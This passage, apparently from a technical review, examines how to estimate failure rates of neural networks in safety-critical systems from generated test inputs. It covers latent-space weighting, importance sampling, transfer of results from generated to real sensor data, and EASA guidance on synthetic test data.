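Pixel space has too many cells for this method, so Zhao and colleagues used VAEs with 8 latent dimensions for digits and 16 for CIFAR-10. They divided the latent space into cells, estimated the cells' weights and kept only those with the highest weights, 170,000 for digits and 23,000 for CIFAR-10. To measure a cell's failure rate, they took many images from it and tested each with small random changes to its pixels. At the reported 0.43 and 6.74 seconds per cell, this takes about 20 hours for digits and 43 for CIFAR-10.

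The image results are not directly comparable with ordinary test error, since they also count failures on slightly altered copies, which a camera may never produce. For the digits, the cell weights cut the estimate from 10.7% to 3.7%. The image estimates have no confidence bounds. Zhao and colleagues suggest keeping enough cells to hold, say, 99% of the weight and assuming that the network always fails in the rest. That is safe, but even a perfect network would then get an estimated failure rate of 1%.

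Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, replaced the ranking of cells with a random sample. They encode the collected images, estimate the density of codes around each one, test k randomly chosen images with small pixel changes, and compute

$$\hat\lambda=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}w_i\,\hat\lambda_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{k}w_i}$$

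where wᵢ is the estimated density at image i. They applied this to a simulated underwater vehicle, compressing its 256 by 256 colour images to eight latent dimensions, and to a real ground robot that reads five kinds of traffic sign. Training on deliberately disturbed images improved the estimated reliability of the underwater vehicle. For the ground robot, it lowered average precision from 0.98 to nearly 0.81, and Dong and colleagues warn that this loss may outweigh the gain in robustness.

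This estimator appears to weight images by frequency twice. Dong and colleagues assume that the collected images are representative of those met in use, in which case a random choice among them already picks common kinds more often. Multiplying by the density favours those kinds again. Suppose that two equally large regions of the latent space hold 90% and 10% of the images, with failure rates of 1% and 10%. The true overall rate is 1.9%. The density is nine times as high in the common region, so the rare region's share of the total weight falls from 10% to 1.2%, and the estimate is 1.1%. An unweighted average of the sampled failure rates would avoid this error.

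*Hierarchical Distribution-Aware Testing of Deep Learning* (2022) uses a similar latent density to choose which images to alter when searching for failures. A distorted weight matters less there because the aim is to find failures, not to estimate how common they are.

### Importance sampling in latent space

If failures are rare, random tests mostly produce passes. With N random draws and a failure probability P, the relative standard error of the estimate is √((1 − P)/(NP)), so a relative standard error of 10% requires about 100/P tests. Suppose a network fails only when one latent coordinate exceeds 4, which happens once in 32,000 draws from the prior. The tester would need about 3.2 million tests to reach that 10%.

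Importance sampling draws codes from another distribution q, called the proposal, that produces failures more often. It then corrects each failure by the likelihood ratio, which is the code's density under the prior p divided by its density under q:

$$\hat P=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\{\text{failure at }z_n\}\,\frac{p(z_n)}{q(z_n)}$$

In the example, the tester can shift the bell curve for that coordinate to centre it on 4. Half the draws now fail, but each failure counts for only exp(8 − 4z), or 0.00034 at z = 4. About 450 tests are enough for the same 10% error. The same principle lets the tester divide tests unevenly between cells, because extra tests don't increase a cell's weight in the sum.

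The saving depends on knowing where the failures are. If the network also fails when the coordinate is below −3.5, the true failure probability is about eight times the estimate. The shifted distribution almost never produces such a code, so the estimate stays near 1 in 32,000 and its calculated standard error stays small. *Monte-Carlo acceleration* (2017) describes how the method can underestimate both the failure probability and the variance when no sample lands in the neglected region.

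The likelihood ratios themselves become unstable in many dimensions. Agapiou, Papaspiliopoulos and colleagues (2015), in *Importance Sampling*, measure the problem by ρ, the average squared likelihood ratio under the proposal. For estimating averages in general, N weighted draws are worth about N/ρ draws from the original distribution. If the proposal changes every dimension in the same way, the losses multiply:

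$$\rho_d=(\rho_1)^d$$

Suppose a tester looks for unusual images by making each coordinate's standard deviation 20% larger. This gives ρ₁ = 1.05, a loss of only 5% in one dimension:

| Latent dimensions | ρ | What 10,000 weighted tests are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.55 | 6,400 |
| 100 | 134 | 74 |
| 512 | 79 billion | Far less than one test |

In 512 dimensions, a few tests would carry nearly all the weight. Agapiou and colleagues stress that the number of dimensions does not itself cause this. Shifting one coordinate to 4 has the same effect on the weights whether the code has one dimension or 512, provided that the tester leaves the other coordinates alone. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) builds on a similar idea, using proposals that have a simple structure outside a few directions, but finding those directions is the difficult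 part.

### Adaptive searches and their errors

The cross-entropy method looks for a good proposal in stages. It draws some codes, keeps those closest to failure, fits a new proposal to them and repeats. This method can also fail in many dimensions. *Improvement of the cross-entropy method in high dimension for failure probability estimation* (2020) explains that when a few codes carry almost all the weight, the fitted spread collapses to zero.

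Kruse, Tzikas and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Importance Sampling Through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows*, ran such searches in the latent space of a normalizing flow, a generative model that can also be run exactly in reverse. They used simulated vehicle states, not images, and compared the search in latent space with the same search among the states themselves:

| Problem | True failure probability | Error in latent space | Error among the states |
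|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, 3 dimensions | 0.72% | +48% | −54% |
| Racing car, 8 dimensions | 0.62% | −4% | −1%, but ±66% between runs |
| F-16 avoiding the ground, 12 dimensions | 0.43% | −61.5% | −100% |

Searching in the latent space helped on the aircraft problem, where searching among the states missed essentially all the failure probability. But the latent estimate was still less than half the true value, even though 20 runs agreed to within about 0.1 percentage points, so agreement between runs is poor evidence that an estimate is right. A second search method in the same latent space was wrong by almost the same amount, which suggests that the error came from something the two methods shared, such as the flow or the ellipsoids that Kruse and colleagues used to approximate the failure regions.

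These failures also weren't rare enough to need a clever method. The latent search used 300,000 samples for the aircraft, and the same number of plain random simulations would have given a standard error of about 3%.

Subset simulation avoids a single large shift by multiplying several moderate probabilities. The tester defines a sequence of nested events, each closer to failure than the last, and estimates the chance of reaching each one from the one before. Five steps with a probability of 0.1 each give a failure probability of 0.00001. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, calculate that this takes about 100,000 samples, compared with 10 million for plain sampling at 10% error. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) warns that too few samples at each step can make the final estimate very inaccurate.

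Subset simulation needs a measure of how close an input is to failure. Wang and colleagues encode inputs with a separate network trained to separate failures from passes, then score each input by its position relative to known failures. They tested this on handwritten digits with small random disturbances. Testing a million random disturbances of each of 100 digits gave an average reference failure rate of 0.403%. Subset simulation with the learned scores gave 0.402–0.403%, while a traditional version gave 0.964%, 2.4 times the reference rate.

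The accuracy is impressive, but the method didn't save many queries in this experiment. It used 660,000 to 715,000, compared with a million for the reference. The method also needs labelled failures before it starts, so it can't discover a kind of failure that nobody has seen.

For some systems, a few measurable quantities can replace the latent code. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) tests a neural network that detects runways, and describes each input by only the glide slope angle and the distance to the runway. It fits a fast statistical model to a small number of real tests, then uses importance sampling on that model. The likelihood ratios are manageable in two dimensions, but the calculation leaves out everything else that varies in the image.

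### Finding failures with diffusion models

Newer methods train a generative model to produce failures directly. Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, first run a simulator with random disturbances, such as sensor noise, and record how close each run comes to failure. They train a diffusion model to generate disturbances meant to bring a run a requested distance from failure. They then request smaller distances, run the simulator on the resulting disturbances, and retrain the model on the runs that have come closest to failure so far. They repeat this until enough of the runs fail.

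One test used a simulated lunar lander that misses its pad in about 1 of every 1.8 million simulations. Plain sampling took 2 billion simulations, equivalent to 520 days on one processor core, to measure that rate and collect failures for comparison. The diffusion method used 100,000 simulations, and 67% of the disturbances it then generated caused failures. Their coverage of the known failures was 0.88 by Naeem and colleagues' measure. A reinforcement-learning method produced failures 91% of the time but had a coverage of only 0.03, so it kept finding nearly the same failure.

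The 67% describes how well the generator works, not how often the system fails, and would be much the same for a system that failed ten times less often. To turn these samples into a probability, the tester would need the likelihood ratio for each disturbance, which the method does not calculate. The method is good for discovering different kinds of failure in up to 1,200 dimensions, but another method has to measure how common they are.

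*Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (Khandait, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) connects this kind of search to importance sampling. The paper considers failures that require both a rare situation, with probability δ, and a rare response to it, with probability ε. If both probabilities are 1 in 1,000, random sampling produces on average one failure per million draws. DiffTilt multiplies the generator's density by exp(βS), where S is a score that should be higher for failures. In the ideal case where S is 1 for every failure and 0 otherwise, β = 13.8 makes about half of all draws fail.

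Khandait and colleagues point out that the generator need not represent the tested system faithfully, because the scores come from real simulations. Real simulations are enough for finding failures, but not for estimating their probability. Undoing the tilt gives the frequency of failures under the generator's distribution, which may differ from their frequency in use.

### Whose frequencies are the weights?

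Every estimate that takes its weights from the prior has the same problem. A cell's share of generated images matches its share of images in use only if the training data has the same proportions as the images in use and the generator has learned them correctly. Zhao and colleagues note that developers often deliberately collect balanced training data instead, so that the network performs well on every class.

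Suppose there are two cells, day and night, and two networks whose failure rates in each cell are known exactly:

| | Share of generated images | Share of images in use | Failure rate, network A | Failure rate, network B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 99% | 70% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Night | 1% | 30% | 5% | 1% |
| Overall, generated images | | | 0.149% | 0.505% |
| Overall, images in use | | | 1.57% | 0.65% |

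With the generator's weights, network A looks more than three times as reliable as B, but in use it fails more than twice as often as B. More tests would not reveal the mistake, because they would only make the wrong overall rates more precise.

A tester who learns the correct weights later can recalculate the sum without repeating any tests, but the result may be imprecise. If 10,000 tests were allocated by the generator's weights, only about 100 were at night, so the standard error of network A's failure rate at night is 2.2 percentage points. The corrected weights give night 30% of the total, so the overall estimate of 1.57% has a standard error of about 0.65 points.

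Wrong weights can also invalidate the bound from the 10,000 cells. If one cell receives 20% of the images in use instead of 0.01%, the 300,000 passed tests no longer support a bound of 1 in 100,000. That cell had only 30 tests, so its failure rate could be as high as 9.5%, which raises the overall bound to 1.9%.

This problem also affects language models. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) describes an evaluation in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another. If 90% of a user's questions resemble the first test and 10% resemble the second, the expected score is 87.3%. If the proportions are reversed, it is 58.8%.

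A tester can get better weights by encoding images recorded in use and counting how many fall in each cell. Nobody has to label the images, so this takes much less work than testing on real images. But successive video frames are nearly identical, so an hour of driving in the rain may be closer to one independent observation than to 100,000. The encoder may also put an unfamiliar scene in an ordinary cell, as with the fallen tree.

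For small logs, a range of weights is more honest than a single value. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), which studies teams of language-model agents, uses the imprecise Dirichlet model. If mₖ of M independent observations fall in cell k, the expected weight lies between

$$\frac{m_k}{M+s}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{m_k+s}{M+s}$$

where s sets how cautious the tester wants to be. With s = 2 and 100 independent drives, none of them in snow, the weight of snow lies between 0 and 2%. If the network fails on half of all snowy images, snow alone could add anything up to 1 percentage point to the overall failure rate.

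A tester can also use a log to estimate the share of future images that will fall in cells not yet seen. This share is about the number of cells seen exactly once, divided by the number of images in the log. If a log has 100,000 independent images and 2,000 cells contain exactly one of them, about 2% of future images will fall in unseen cells. A tester who gives those cells zero weight leaves their failures out of the estimate.

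## Whether results on generated inputs carry over to the real sensor

Even with the correct weights, a failure rate estimated from generated images is right only if the network fails as often on real images as on generated ones. How much this matters depends on whether a developer wants to claim that the network fails on a particular real scene, that one network is better than another, or that the real failure rate is below some figure. Generated tests support the last claim least well.

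Let P be the sensor distribution, Q the generator distribution, and F the set of images on which the network fails. The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set of images:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\sup_A\,|P(A)-Q(A)|$$

The real failure rate is P(F) and the generated one is Q(F). Since F is one of the sets A,

$$|P(F)-Q(F)|\le \mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$$

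The bound assumes that the oracle labels every image correctly, and any label errors add to the difference. A tester who doesn't know where the network fails can't improve on the bound, because F might be the set on which P and Q differ most.

For a vehicle, each input is a sequence of images, and the distances between the generated and real distributions can add up over the frames. If the distance is up to 0.0001 at every frame, given the frames before it, the distance over 200 frames can reach 0.02.

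### What a claim of 1 in 10,000 requires

If the network has passed enough generated tests to show that its failure rate on generated images is practically zero, the bound limits the real failure rate to the total variation distance. Claiming a real failure rate of at most 1 in 10,000 therefore requires the distance to be at most 0.0001.

Samples of images can show that the distance is large. If a classifier correctly labels 70% of images as real or generated, when given equal numbers of each, the distance is at least 2 × 0.7 − 1 = 0.4. At a distance of 0.0001, even the best possible classifier would be right only 50.005% of the time, and distinguishing that from guessing takes about 400 million images.

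If a classifier does no better than guessing, the distance may still be large, because another classifier might do better. Suppose the generator draws equally from N possible images and the camera delivers only a random half of them. The distance is ½, but no classifier can tell the two samples apart until images start to repeat, which takes about √N images. With 10^20 possible images, that is about 10 billion. Real cameras don't deliver a random half of all images, but no practical sample can rule out such cases, so a tester has to rule them out by making an assumption about images.

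### Inputs beyond the generator's reach

Suppose 5% of real inputs show snow or something else that the generator can't produce. These inputs have a probability of 0.05 under P and 0 under Q, so the distance is at least 0.05. The bound on the real failure rate then stays at 5% or more, even after a billion passes on generated images. If u is the share of such inputs, s the failure rate on them and r the failure rate on the rest, the real failure rate is

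$$(1-u)\,r+u\,s$$

With u = 0.05 and r = 0, this can range from 0 to 5%. To lower the upper limit to 1 in 10,000, the developer has to show that s is at most 0.2%, which takes about 1,500 real tests without a failure in snow and the other missing conditions.

That works only for gaps that someone has noticed. If an unnoticed kind of scene makes up 1 in 10,000 real inputs, the developer needs about 30,000 independent real images for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If people labelled those images and the network passed them all, the results would support the claim of 1 in 10,000 directly, without a generator.

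Changing the camera can affect results as much as changing the weather. In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) moved a published vehicle detector to a car with five differently placed cameras. Its mean average precision, a detection score from 0 to 1, was only 0.041, even with the correct calibration. Without retraining the detector, they raised the score to 0.420 by re-rendering the images to match the original cameras and correcting the detector's assumptions about camera position and frame rate. Results from a generator trained on one vehicle's images may therefore not hold for the same network in another vehicle, even on the same roads.

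### Weaker assumptions

A tester who is willing to assume something about the network or the images can replace total variation with a quantity that is easier to bound:

| Route | What it gives | What the tester must assume |
|---|---|---|
| Distance over a class of functions | The two failure rates differ by at most the largest difference in averages over the class | The network's failures, as a function of the image, belong to the class |
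| Smoothness | The average errors differ by at most L × W, where W is the average distance images must move to turn one distribution into the other | The network's error changes by at most L per unit of distance |
| Density ratio | The real failure rate is at most C times the generated one | No set of images is more than C times as probable in use as in the generator's output |
| Agreement within cells | The real failure rate is the sum of the cells' generated rates, weighted by use | Real and generated images in the same cell fail equally often |

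The distance can be measured if it is restricted to a limited class of functions. With 1,000 functions whose values lie between 0 and 1, a sample of 10,000 real images is enough to estimate all their averages to within 2.3 percentage points at 95% confidence. That is precise enough to be useful for a failure rate of 10%, but not for one of 0.01%. It is also hard to know whether the class includes the function that indicates when the network fails. For instance, the features used to compute the FID may barely change with the object on which a network fails.

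Failure itself isn't smooth, because it jumps from 0 to 1 at the decision boundary. The tester therefore has to use a graded error that reaches 1 before the network gives a wrong answer. Suppose this error changes by at most L = 2 per unit of distance, on the scale that Katz and colleagues used for runway images, where changing one pixel from black to white is a distance of 1. The generated images would then have to lie within 0.00005 of their real counterparts on average to add no more than 0.0001 to the failure rate.

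The density ratio is the most attractive option for rare failures because it multiplies the generated failure rate by C instead of adding to it. With C = 10, a generated failure rate of 1 in 100,000 guarantees a real rate of at most 1 in 10,000, and a tester can easily run the 300,000 generated tests needed. But if there is even one kind of real scene that the generator never produces, C is infinite. The bound also has to hold in the small regions where the network fails, which is hard to check because a sample contains few images from them.

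Most cell-by-cell estimates assume that a network fails at the same rate on generated and real images within a cell. Testers can check this where they have labelled real images. With 300 real images in a cell and a failure rate of 5%, the check is accurate to within about 2.5 percentage points. The assumption looks doubtful for handwritten digits, because two networks in the CIT4DNN experiments disagreed on generated digits at more than twice the highest rate possible on real ones.

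### Reproducing a failure in the real world

The tester needs none of these assumptions if they can reproduce a failure with the real sensor. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this for robot policies, the networks that turn camera images and instructions into movements. They adapted the video generator Veo to predict what a robot's four cameras would show after each movement. The adapted Veo is a world model, a generator whose next images depend on the tested system's actions. They then edited hazards into the starting image and let the policy act in the generated video.

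In one generated video, a robot told to grab a red block quickly touched a person's hand with its gripper. In another, the robot closed a laptop with a pair of scissors still on it. Choromanski and colleagues set up the same scenes with real props and observed the same unsafe behaviour. These tests confirm the two failures, even if the generator is poor in other respects. They don't show how often such failures happen, and the policy may still be unsafe in other scenes where the generated videos show no failure.

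Failures that nobody has reproduced need more caution. In another video, a new object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling something else. *WM-Cov* (2026), a method for measuring how thoroughly a driving system has been tested in a world model, lists other problems, including duplicate failures, unrealistic movement and roads that don't match the map. It counts a generated run as evidence only after an audit. A valid generated image is enough to show a weakness in the network, but only a real recording or a physical test can show that the weakness matters on input from the real camera.

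### Comparing networks

Generated images can show which of two networks fails less often even when they give the wrong failure rate for each, because the generator's flaws, like label errors, partly cancel out in a comparison. Suppose two networks fail on 9% and 6% of generated images but on 4% and 2% of real ones. The generated rates are too high by 5 and 4 percentage points, but the order is right. It would be wrong only if the generator's flaws hurt the better network much more than the other.

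Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces*, tested this on a large scale. They ran 24 face-recognition networks on 12 synthetic and 7 real test sets. The networks had to decide whether two pictures showed the same person, and Borsukiewicz and colleagues compared the rankings using four error measures. The table shows five of the synthetic sets, with a rank correlation of 1 meaning the same order as on real faces:

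| Synthetic test set | How its makers generated it | Average rank correlation with real sets | FID from real sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| MorphFace | Diffusion with a 3D face model | 0.87 | 32–64 |
| Vec2Face | GAN | 0.87 | 52–92 |
| CemiFace | Diffusion | 0.65 | 26–58 |
| SynMulti-PIE | GAN | 0.03 | 122–182 |
| ControlFace10k | Diffusion | −0.52 | 230–352 |

The two best generated sets agreed with the real sets about as well as the real sets agreed with each other. ControlFace10k tended to rank the networks in reverse order, although its makers had designed it for evaluation. A very high FID suggested that a set was unreliable, but the lowest FID didn't identify the best set. CemiFace had the lowest values and ranked the networks only moderately well.

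Absolute scores were less reliable, even on MorphFace and Vec2Face, the sets that were good enough for ranking. Accuracy on these sets differed from accuracy on real faces by about 3 percentage points on average. But at a threshold strict enough to never accept the wrong person, which a security system may need, the share of genuine pairs that a network rejected differed by an average of 24 points.

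These results may somewhat overstate how well the method would work for a tester with a new generator. Borsukiewicz and colleagues used the same real data to pick the best two of 12 sets and to measure how good those two were. The 24 networks also varied widely in quality, which makes them easier to rank than two successive versions of one product. Seven were trained only on synthetic faces, in some cases from the same generators that supplied the test sets.

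Robot experiments show a similar pattern. Choromanski and colleagues ran eight policies on 80 combinations of scene and instruction, in generated video and on real robots. The generated results ranked the policies accurately, but the predicted success rates were too low. For the best policy, the video model also predicted which changes would reduce performance most. Added toys had the least effect, a new background had more, and an unfamiliar object to pick up had the most. The correlation between predicted and real success rates under these changes was 0.86.

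*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports an even higher correlation of 0.983 for six policies, each evaluated in the same 90 sessions. But the world model received the policies' action sequences as input and predicted only what would follow, so the experiment did not test whether a policy would react to generated images as it does to real ones.

Predicted success rates can also correlate highly with real ones and still be far off. If three policies succeed in 90%, 80% and 70% of real trials and the model predicts 45%, 40% and 35%, the correlation is 1. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), a survey, finds that predicted and real success rates don't always match but that the predictions are useful for ranking.

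### What driving companies have published

Driving companies have published less detail. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) compares six versions of Xiaomi's driving policy in a world model and in real vehicles. The versions ranked in the same order in both settings for each of the two behaviours that the company gives as examples, hazardous lane changes and late braking. Two rankings of six versions would match exactly by chance only once in 720 times, so this is evidence that the two settings agree.

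The correlations, −0.88 for lane changes and −0.84 for late braking, are harder to interpret. Xiaomi doesn't explain why they are negative, though that would make sense if one test counted good outcomes and the other counted bad ones. With only six versions, the 95% confidence interval for the lane-change correlation runs from about −0.99 to −0.24. Xiaomi gives no failure rates for either test. Few or no people appeared in 97.7% of the driving clips used to train the world model, so the agreement may not extend to crowded streets.

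Other companies give no numbers that readers can check. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, Wayve, a British developer of driving software, says that tests in its GAIA-3 model closely mirror real driving and that it rejects only a fifth as many synthetic tests as before. *X-World 1.6* (2026) mentions that internal road testers noticed improvements in a policy trained in its world model.

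Waymo (2026) announced a world model that can simulate a tornado or an elephant on the road, but gave no figure for how closely its output matches real driving. The model also generates lidar readings for events that Waymo's cars have never recorded, so there are no real readings to compare them with. Stanford HAI's *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* concludes that no existing benchmark gives policymakers an adequate basis for judging world models for safety-critical use.

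Agreement on single frames would not be enough for a driving system, because a planner can score better on recorded frames and still drive less safely. When Zhu and colleagues trained a route planner further, its score on recorded frames rose from 0.698 to 0.809. But in simulated driving, where each decision affects what the planner sees next, its success rate fell from 82.2% to 78.1% and its collision rate rose from 4.4% to 12.2%.

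### Correcting a large generated sample with a small real one

If the tester has some labelled real images, prediction-powered inference can use them to correct an estimate from generated ones. The tester takes n real images that people have labelled and makes a generated twin of each, for example by encoding and decoding it. Let Yᵢ be 1 if the network fails on real image i and 0 if it passes. Let fᵢ be an automatic verdict on the twin, such as whether two networks disagree about it. The tester then makes twins of N further real images, which nobody has to label, and records the verdicts f′ⱼ. The estimated real failure rate is

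$$\hat R=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}f'_j+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-f_i)$$

The first average is the estimate from the large set of generated inputs. The second measures the error in the automatic verdicts and corrects for it.

Suppose n = 1,000. The network fails on 50 of the real images, the automatic verdict records 60 failures among their twins, and in 45 pairs both images fail. Among 100,000 further twins, 5.6% fail. The estimated failure rate on real images is 5.6% + (5.0% − 6.0%) = 4.6%, with a standard error of 0.45 percentage points. The 1,000 labelled images alone give 5.0%, with a standard error of 0.69 points. Without the twins, people would have to label about 2,300 real images to reduce the standard error to 0.45 points.

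The gain depends on whether the same images fail in both forms. If only 25 of the failures coincided, the standard error would be 0.78 points, worse than ignoring the twins. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, avoid this by multiplying every f by a weight, which shrinks towards zero when the twins are uninformative. With the best weight, the variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat R)=\frac{1}{n}\Big(1-\frac{N}{N+n}\,\rho^2\Big)\mathrm{Var}(Y)$$

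where ρ is the correlation between the real and generated results. In the example ρ is 0.81, so the 1,000 labelled images would be worth about 2,900. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a matching rule of thumb, that the method cuts the real sample needed by about ρ², and finds that the formulas become less accurate with fewer than 20 labelled samples.

Luo and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA applied the method to 138 recorded drives through intersections, each paired with a simulated version, plus 781 further simulations. The method reduced the variance of the estimated average closest distance to another vehicle by 82.9%. Achieving the same variance with real drives alone would have required 807. But the simulator reconstructs recorded scenes, which probably makes agreement with real results much easier than for a generator that creates new scenes. In a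 test on a four-legged robot, the correlation between simulated and real results was only 0.07, and the method gave almost no benefit.

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, report more modest savings. When a robot arm picked up 60 different objects, the average correlation was 0.72, and up to 700 extra simulations saved just over 25% of the real trials. Simulation didn't help in a test of another policy, where the correlation was −0.05.

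### What the pairing requires

The labelled images must be a random sample from the same population as the N further images, and that population must be the images the sensor produces in use. These conditions are easy to break. Badithela and colleagues took most of their extra simulated objects from public collections of 3D models, because no large collection pairs real objects with matching models. Their guarantee therefore holds only if those objects resemble the real ones in the ways that affect the robot.

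With a latent generator, drawing the N further images from the prior instead of making twins of real ones can bias the estimate. Suppose that in the earlier example 8% of images from the prior fail, because some codes fall in prior holes. The estimate becomes 8% − 1% = 7% instead of 4.6%, and drawing more codes makes it more precise without correcting the error. *PERRY* (2025) likewise distinguishes standard prediction-powered inference, which adds predicted labels to existing observations, from generating the observations too, which requires a different method.

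A new task sometimes has no real images. *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) uses earlier tasks that have both real and synthetic data to estimate the gap between real and synthetic results. It assumes that the new task is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that any of them could equally well have been the new one. That might be reasonable if the new task is another city like many earlier ones, but not if it is the first winter task after ten on dry roads.

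Pairing real images with generated twins also can't remove the need for real data when failures are rare. The network will fail on some real images but pass on their twins, for instance because a small obstacle is missing from the twin, and only labelled real images can reveal these cases. If 1,000 labelled real images contain no such case, the rate could still be 0.3%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 labelled real images, as many as testing the network on real images alone.

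## What automotive and aviation guidance says about generated test data

Regulators and standards bodies have begun to set out the evidence they expect for neural networks in aircraft and road vehicles. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives the most detailed guidance on test data, in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning. EASA accepts synthetic data to supplement real data, but prefers real data for the final test. It measures coverage by operating conditions such as altitude and weather, and none of its objectives for data and learning involves latent cells.

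### Status of the aviation documents

EASA published Issue 02 in March 2024 as early guidance. It isn't binding by itself, but EASA can refer to it in the terms of a certification project. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and more autonomous systems, and took comments until 12 August.

EASA's binding rules are still at the proposal stage. In November 2025, it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 in response to the EU's AI Act. A second proposal will connect the notice's general requirements to existing aviation rules. EASA told the trade publisher Halldale, for *Navigating the Runway*, that organisations will have to ensure that training, validation and test data accurately represent the conditions of use.

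SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a more detailed industry standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. They were aiming for June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published a roadmap for AI safety assurance in 2024 that sets priorities but does not give developers a checklist for test data. It distinguishes networks that stop learning before deployment from networks that continue to learn in service. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026), a study of an AI-enabled simulator of UK airspace, notes that both EASA and the FAA consider real-time learning incompatible with current certification. The study raises this because its simulator may one day update itself from live data, and validation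 would then always lag behind the current version. A latent generator that kept learning from camera images would have the same problem, and its cells would change with every update.

### Where synthetic data may be used

EASA allows developers to add synthetic data to a training set when the collected data are incomplete or unrepresentative. It says test data should ideally be real, with synthetic data added where appropriate, for example at or beyond the limits of normal flight.

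EASA makes one exception, for surrogate models, which are networks that approximate a slower, more detailed model. Their test sets may consist entirely of the detailed model's output. This is reasonable because the detailed model defines the correct answer. A runway detector has no such model to approximate, so its test images have to represent what a camera would capture.

EASA lists models, digital twins and virtual sensors as possible sources of synthetic data but does not distinguish learned generators from physics-based simulators. The difference matters most in the cases for which EASA suggests synthetic data. A simulator based on geometry can render a runway as seen from an aircraft banked at 50 degrees, even if the lighting is wrong. A VAE trained on ordinary approaches has no examples of that view, and its rarest codes mostly produce unusual combinations of features from its training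 data. Developers could train the VAE on simulator images instead, as Katz and colleagues did with their GAN, but they would then have to justify both the simulator and the generator.

EASA also requires an independent test set that shares no data point with the training or validation data. Generated images break this rule if the generator has copied its training images. Even without copies, a test set from a generator trained on the same images as the detector may satisfy the wording of the rule but not its purpose.

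EASA warns that developers may need a new independent test set if a test leads them to change the training data. They can easily draw new codes from the same generator, but the resulting test set probably would not count as independent.

### Completeness in operating conditions

EASA's suggested check for completeness is much like latent coverage. Developers list the operating parameters, divide each into intervals, and count the data points in each combination of intervals. The parameters come from the operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions for which the network is designed. Unlike latent dimensions, they have names and units, so one combination might be approaches in light rain from 2 to 3 kilometres away.

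EASA also asks developers to confirm that they evaluated the network on all pairs of ODD parameters. If each parameter is divided into intervals, this amounts to two-way coverage. Filling every box would be much harder, because eight parameters with five intervals each give 390,625 boxes but only 28 × 25 = 700 pairs of intervals.

Principal component analysis is the closest EASA comes to a latent method. It projects the data onto two or three dimensions for people to inspect. EASA expects the points to fill the plot evenly and treats clusters or empty areas as possible signs of missing data. But the axes come from the data, as they do for VAE cells, so a condition missing from the data leaves no visible gap.

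EASA acknowledges that a few operating parameters may not describe images in enough detail, since nobody can list every possible background. Latent cells could help by varying the background within each combination of named conditions, much as Mozumder and colleagues suggested for written requirements. EASA doesn't propose this, but it seems the most natural use of latent coverage in its framework.

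### Representativeness

A data set is complete if it contains every required condition, and representative if those conditions appear in the right proportions. EASA asks for data sampled independently and from the right distribution. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) similarly bases performance requirements on an input distribution that reflects the intended operating environment. A covering array can't show that data is representative, because it spreads tests across combinations regardless of how often they occur in use.

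EASA describes several statistical checks, including a function that should give a high probability to data sets from the right distribution and a low probability to others. The VAE-based filters used in latent testing make a similar check on individual images, but developers would need to show that their own filter rejects invalid images that closely resemble valid ones, such as a taxiway that looks like a runway.

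MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) reports on a two-year research project for EASA. The consortium identified more than fifteen factors that influence the completeness and representativeness of data, and tested methods for assessing these properties on tables, images and speech. No method could isolate even a few of the factors, and every method needed careful expert analysis. The results for speech embeddings, which are learned codes for recordings, were unhelpful. The consortium's views aren't EASA's official position, but its findings make it unlikely that a single latent score could show that test data are complete and representative.

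EASA also wants a generalisation bound, which limits how far the network's error in use can exceed its error during development. One classical bound is

$$\sqrt{\frac{d\,\ln(2N/d)+\ln(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

where N is the number of training images, δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails, and d measures how complicated a pattern this type of network can fit. With d = 1 million and N = 10 million, the bound is 55 percentage points, which is useless. EASA accepts that bounds of this kind are often too loose for large networks and suggests using a large test set instead. About 18,400 random test images are enough to estimate a failure rate to within 1 percentage point at 95% confidence.

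A generator could produce that many images in a few hours, but testing on them would bound the failure rate only for generated images. If the developers chose the latent codes with a covering array, they couldn't calculate even that bound, because the calculation requires random draws.

### When the generator needs qualification

Developers qualify a tool by showing that they can rely on its output for a stated purpose. In a paper for aviation authorities in the Asia-Pacific region, EASA (2026) proposes that an AI-based tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If a safety-related activity relies on the output without such a check, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk.

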